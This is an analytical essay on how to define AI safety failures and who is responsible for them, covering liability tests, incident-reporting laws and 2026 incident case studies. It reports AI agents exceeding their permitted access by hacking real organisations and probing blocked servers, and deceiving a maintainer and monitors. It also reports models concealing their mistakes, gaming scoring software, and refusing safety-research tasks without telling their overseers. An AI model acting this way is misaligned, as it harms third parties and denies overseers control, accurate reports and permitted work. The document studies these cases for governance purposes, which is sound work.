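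None of these tests can replace the harm criterion, because they all require an estimate of harm. The *Restatement* refers to foreseeable risks of harm, British law weighs precautions against risk, and Calabresi adds up the costs of accidents. If losing a database did no harm, no test would require anyone to prevent it. The tests help decide whether a developer should have had a fix for a dangerous failure, but only after someone has established that the failure is dangerous.

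The British test is the most useful of the three for neglect because it requires the developer to justify its inaction. Under the American rule, the injured person usually has to find the better design. Automated research could make that easier, since an expert witness might retrain a copy of the model and show that the deletions stop. But the expert would need access to the model, and newer agents might find a fix that nobody could have found when the model was released.

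Calabresi's test has a different weakness. The party with the cheapest remedy may not know that it needs one. A deployer can remove deletion rights for £400, but perhaps only the developer knows how often the agent deletes live data. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking instead which party can best compare the costs and act on the result. That test would often assign responsibility to the developer, or at least give it a reason to share what it knows.

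### When the better remedy lies outside the model

Safety engineers have a more basic objection to judging failures by what developers can do. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, describes safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. On this view, a model alone cannot be unsafe, because it causes harm only when people or other machines act on its output. The chapter treats models as unreliable components and discusses how to build safe systems from them.

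Making a component more reliable doesn't always make the system safer. In Leveson's example, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas before the pressure gets too high can make a tank with thinner walls safer.

More training is like the thicker walls. It cuts deletions from 40 to 8, but if deployers respond by abandoning their backups, all 8 will be permanent, compared with 10 permanent losses before. If the backups always worked, no loss would be permanent, even with no change to the agent. The chapter also recommends human oversight, safety controls outside the model, and isolation that stops one component's mistake from spreading to others.

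The system view is right about where many of the best remedies are, but it is less helpful in deciding who should act. A developer can correct a fault once for 10,000 deployers, who would otherwise each have to discover it and guard against it. Some harmful outputs also have hardly any system around them. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the system may consist of only the chatbot and a criminal user.

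Controls outside the model also work best against accidental faults, because an AI agent may produce output that defeats them. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 8 of these, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 8 reached the top three in its group, so the controls seem to have worked. However, the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

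Human oversight has limits too. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the duties attached to a person's role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with their other duties. A rule that the driver of an automated car must take over instantly is not achievable. Such rules can turn the nearest person into a "liability sink", who absorbs the legal liability for a whole system's failure, or a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent, but note that only the driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

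A developer could make the same mistake when it calculates what users could have prevented. It can tell users to watch the agent, but it cannot make them do it. If watching would stop every deletion but only one user in ten follows the advice, the advice prevents about 10 per cent of deletions.

### Cause, blame and the duty to repair

People do not judge developers especially leniently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants read about a fictional bank hack. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party's contribution.

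In the first study, a user asked an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses, and the user 42. In the second study, the user explicitly ordered the hack, and participants gave the user 82 and the AI 62. In the third, the AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the bank, and participants gave the person 93 and the AI 27. People evidently don't just blame whoever acted last, and they hold a human more responsible than an AI for the same decision.

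The fourth study added a developer to both versions of the story. Where the user ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it to stay ahead of competitors. Where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not done enough testing, and the user had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised. The average ratings were:

| Party | User ordered hack: cause | Blame | Likelihood without party | AI chose hack: cause | Blame | Likelihood without party |
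|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 59 | 38 | 36 | 57 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 24 | 73 | 68 | 19 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 29 | 82 | 82 | 28 |

Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a known danger or neglected to look for one, even though they rated the developer that had not tested properly as less able to foresee the harm (62, compared with 81). This fits the view that neglect should not reduce a developer's responsibility. The developer in the story said that it expected users to supervise the system continuously, but participants blamed the user who went shopping much less than the developer.

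The ratings suggest that people don't choose causes by asking what would have prevented the harm. The user who ordered the hack got the highest score for causing it, although participants thought the hack might well have happened without him and probably would not have happened without the AI. His intention seems to have counted for more. The way the AI was described also affected the ratings. The user who had asked only for money scored 51 as a cause in the second study, where the AI was a single system, but 25 in the fifth, where the AI was divided into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out.

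These results come from one invented crime, and the developer had done something wrong in both versions. The results therefore can't show how people would judge a careful developer whose model has a fault that nobody can fix. Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask who should repair the system, which is a separate question from who caused the harm or deserves the blame.

Porter and colleagues keep these questions apart by distinguishing four kinds of responsibility: being a cause, having duties because of one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. They suggest treating something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the database case, the agent's command and its deletion rights both qualify, and the user's vague request may too. In their framework, being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for either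 legal liability or moral responsibility.

Someone can have a duty because of their role, even if they didn't cause the problem. A deployer may have to restore a customer's database even if only the developer was at fault. Porter and colleagues also hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot have legal or moral duties, so after tracing a deletion to the model, we still have to work out who must act.

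In the database case, it would be unfair to blame the user for wording a request the way most people would. The developer deserves blame if it skipped £300 of training that it had good reason to think would save valuable data. But the deployer can withdraw deletion rights today, so it may have the most urgent duty to act, even if the developer deserves all the blame.

The leak of patients' records is different because the developer has no fix, and nobody can fairly blame it for not applying one. It can still warn hospitals about the weakness, report leaks where the law requires it, and keep looking for a fix. Meanwhile, the hospital can stop the agent from sending email.

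## How do the definitions classify the AI incidents of 2026?

Lawmakers have mostly used harm to define which failures developers must report, but they disagree about how much harm is required and whether a risk of harm is enough.

### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that only risks one of these results doesn't count. A breach of obligations need not involve harm, though, since a company can break a data-protection rule without leaving anyone worse off.

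California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It recognises four kinds of *critical safety incident*, and three of them require harm:

- death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's parameters;
- death or injury that results from losing control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

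The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 AI incidents from a criminological perspective. They think nearly all fall outside the Californian definition, but leave the final answer to legal analysis.

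New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it covered none of the 2026 incidents. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 defines a *safety incident* as either a known case of critical harm or an event that provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Qualifying events include a model acting autonomously when no user asked it to. Lawmakers later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law.

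The definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have no legal force, but they separate harm from risk more clearly. The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including violations of rights, and an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

| Definition | Is harm required? | Can risk be enough? | Does it matter what the developer could have done? |
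|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (EU) | Yes, except for a breach of rights obligations | No | No |
| Critical safety incident (California) | For three kinds out of four | Only for deception of the developer | No |
| Safety incident (New York, 2025 text) | No | Yes, with demonstrable evidence | Only if another person inflicted the harm |
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes, counting violations of rights as harm | No | No |
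| AI hazard (OECD) | No | Yes, if harm is plausible | No |

Only New York's 2025 text refers to what a developer could have done. If another person uses a model to inflict critical harm, the harm counts as the result of the developer's activities only if, among other things, better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. This is a manipulability test, but it applies only to misuse. In Europe, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report possible corrective measures along with a serious incident, but those measures do not affect whether the incident counts as serious.

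### How incident databases sort cases

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects both harms and near misses, and held more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the database to identify how AI systems come to do harm. It drew categories from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The study includes a case only if the harm is directly linked to what the AI system did.

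Hoffmann distinguishes six mechanisms of harm. Intentional harm comes from systems designed to do harm, from misuse, or from attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm comes from AI failures (errors, malfunctions or bias), from failures of human oversight, or from *integration*, where harm results from using a system in a particular setting.

This scheme starts with harm but partly sorts cases by who could prevent them. Hoffmann separates misuse from harmful design because misuse calls for measures aimed at users and harmful design calls for measures aimed at developers. A break-in by an AI agent is harder to place. It looks like a cyberattack, but if no person intended it, it has to go under unintentional harm, either as an AI failure or as a failure of oversight. Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once.

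Other researchers choose one main failure for each incident, which brings back the problem of causal selection. In one case from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a school's weapon detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, although they thought the system's mistake was ordinary and blamed its severity on the school's procedures. Two coders classified incidents independently. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, both below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require for firm conclusions.

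### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without many of the safeguards that OpenAI provides for customers. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet and turned an internal software store into a message board. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, which found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

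The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents based on another model copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Investigators disagree about why the agents broke in. Hugging Face's engineers thought the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring software, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the right answer but expected the software to check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

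OpenAI now isolates its test environments more strictly. It also requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

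### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

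Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic added in September that it had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and then gained access to a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

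Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company paused outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built software that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. Prompts should also include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of the earlier claim that the model had no access to it.

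### The AI Security Institute's runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with agents based on seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

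The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that some actions had limited effects but none led to real-world harm. Its staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI is introducing live monitoring, finer controls on internet access, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

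### A blocked download in Australia

An agent can also cross a boundary when nobody has asked it to hack anything. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe research by Transluce, an independent laboratory, on agents doing ordinary data retrieval in May and June 2026. On three occasions, agents that could not get data by normal means tried to attack the organisations that held it. In one case, the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, blocked an agent from downloading a dataset. The agent probed for a weakness within minutes, then obtained the same file from a server that was not meant for the public.

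The probe failed and the file was already public, so it is hard to say that anyone was harmed. Transluce linked two of the three attempts to the OpenAI agents involved in the wider activity, so OpenAI is probably the developer in the Australian case. OpenAI's training in stopping safely targets the same pattern, in which an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle.

### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies three criteria to the four cases. The harm criterion requires actual harm, except where the table mentions risk. The statistical criterion can identify failures, but it can't distinguish safety failures from other failures.

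| Case | Harm | Statistical | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Safety failure | Depends on the reference class | Safety failure |
| Anthropic's exercises | Safety failure | Failure for Mythos 5, unclear for the others | Safety failure |
| AISI's runs | Safety failure only if risk counts | Failure for Mythos 5, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably a safety failure |
| Blocked download | Probably not, even if risk counts | Not enough data | Probably preventable, but nobody has measured the effect |

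#### Harm without risk, and risk without harm

Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code in both Anthropic's exercises and AISI's runs. In one case, outside systems ran the code, so it was an AI incident under the OECD's definitions. In the other, a careful maintainer rejected the code, so it was an AI hazard. Both were safety failures if the harm criterion includes risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue against classifying by outcome, because nobody knows the outcome when someone has to decide whether to stop the agent.

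The published accounts include no deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion, so the harm-based parts of California's definition don't apply. The provision on deception doesn't seem to cover AISI's case either, because the agent deceived a maintainer, not its developer. The provision comes closer to fitting another of Lemieux and Abouzeid's cases, in which, during training, instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI's monitoring caught this only after six weeks. The incident happened outside any test of deception, as the provision requires, but it would also have to demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe.

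European law is harder to apply. The break-ins may have seriously harmed property or breached obligations to protect personal data, but the published accounts don't establish either. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may exclude OpenAI's internal research model.

The blocked download in Australia posed little danger. The agent could have reported that the download had failed, but it instead did something that its user would presumably not have wanted. If so, the tendency test would identify misalignment in a case that the harm criterion mostly ignores. The traffic jam outside the ski resort was roughly the reverse, since it was dangerous but involved no misalignment.

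#### Normal compared with whom?

About 58 per cent of the agents that used OpenAI's message board joined the attack, so an attacker was behaving normally compared with the other agents on the board. The attackers look abnormal when compared with earlier versions of the same model, because OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of its infrastructure had both increased during training.

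AISI's figures suit the statistical criterion better, because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The average of the seven models' rates is 3.4 per cent, and the standard deviation is 7.2 percentage points. Mythos 5 is 2.4 standard deviations worse than average, so it counts as faulty if the cut-off is 2. With a cut-off of 2.5, no model could count as faulty, because no model in a group of seven can be more than 2.45 standard deviations from the average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is slightly better than average, although one of its agents took two undesirable actions that AISI had not authorised.

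Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The nine runs are therefore not independent tests of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's figures depend even more on the comparison. The company reported break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Break-ins were presumably rare mostly because models were seldom in such a situation.

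Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did the same in about 30 per cent of the simulated runs, so Mythos 5 was unusually reckless by comparison.

#### What could the developer have done?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This reduction of at least 99 per cent is well above the 50 per cent threshold used for the deleted database. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

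ExploitGym tests how well a model can hack, so filters that stop it from hacking would make the result useless. But monitoring and isolation can contain a model without making it less able to solve the tasks. Under the manipulability criterion, the break-in is therefore OpenAI's safety failure, even if the company had a good reason to switch off its usual filters.

Anthropic could have prevented its own incidents by making sure the exercises were offline, as the company itself believes. Irregular could have prevented them the same way. Better training might also have helped. The drop from 80 to 30 per cent in the simulation would mean preventing 62.5 per cent of the harmful actions, but it compares different models, which may differ in many ways. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced a tendency to misread evidence. This is better evidence about training, although the test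 measured the models' reasoning rather than break-ins.

The most obvious remedies for AISI's runs were for AISI to restrict internet access or watch the agents as they worked. Anthropic and OpenAI had not set up the exercise, so their main remedy was training. The simulation suggests that training can make such behaviour rarer, but neither company has shown how much training would have changed these runs.

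Victims may also have ways to prevent an incident. Hugging Face's security software linked the early signs of the attack but didn't alert the on-call staff. If the manipulability criterion applied to every party, the break-in would also count as Hugging Face's failure. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that being able to prevent someone else's unauthorised conduct doesn't by itself create a duty to do so. They assign the main responsibility for prevention to developers in most cases, and some of it to testers and online platform operators. They treat this responsibility as separate from blame and legal liability.

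### Was the test at fault, or the model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, Claude attacked real systems because its instructions had wrongly told it that they could not be real. By September the company had concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The harm criterion and the simple manipulability criterion classify the incidents the same way under either explanation, because what the models did and the value of disconnecting the exercises from the internet are the same in both. The explanations differ on whether the company also needed to repair the models.

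Anthropic changed its mind partly because it tested possible fixes. It restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, edited the evidence the model saw, and checked whether its behaviour changed. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised it, so unclear authorisation explains much of its behaviour. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

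Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 was able to recognise a real system. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model pieces of output from the incident without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the output came from a real system than the model had been during the exercise. Under the tendency test, this points to misalignment rather than a lack of ability, although the missing context might explain some of the difference.

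The research model, the newest of the three models, may have stopped its attack only by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic's July report had cautiously noted that it behaved best of the three because it stopped.

Faulty tasks are another possible explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But other agents behaved in the same way with correct instructions, so faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that a task no model has solved is not necessarily impossible. Researchers would have to compare solvable and unsolvable tasks under the same safeguards to find out how much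 difference an impossible task makes.

Unclear permission is a weaker explanation for the Hugging Face break-in. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then put the goal first. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Such records are imperfect evidence of why a model acted, but they suggest that the agents had some reason to suspect the attack was not allowed.

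Lemieux and Abouzeid consider technical explanations alongside their own criminological ones. *Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, explains much of the Hugging Face incident at least as well as their idea that agents improvise when legitimate routes are blocked, and they conclude that the available evidence fits both. For both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's exercises, they have high confidence that an AI agent carried out the actions and medium confidence in the explanation. A definition that depends on why a system failed will therefore be harder to apply than one that depends only on what it did or what would have stopped it.

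### A refusal that nobody noticed

Departing from instructions isn't always bad. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an internal Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked Claude agents to invent new kinds of misaligned behaviour so that they could test their defences. One agent declined and recorded its reasons in a shared notebook, and later agents that read the notebook declined too. The measurements looked normal, and staff took three days to notice.

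The agents did not do what the researchers expected, so they failed by Leveson's definition. The failure set back some safety research, which is a kind of harm, and Anthropic could presumably have prevented it by monitoring the notebook. But many people would want an agent to be able to refuse a request that it treats as wrong. Anthropic corrected the process without condemning or endorsing the refusal.

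Lemieux and Abouzeid propose judging such departures by how the agent makes them. An acceptable departure should be authorised or within a stated scope, visible at the time to whoever is entitled to object, open to being overruled by an accountable person, and logged. By this standard, the fault in the notebook case was that nobody in charge knew about the refusal. Visibility alone isn't enough, since one of AISI's agents posted public messages inviting other agents to collaborate. The proposal doesn't specify who is entitled to object. In the cases they studied, the developer or the tester judged what was acceptable, and nobody consulted the maintainer the agent had tried to deceive.
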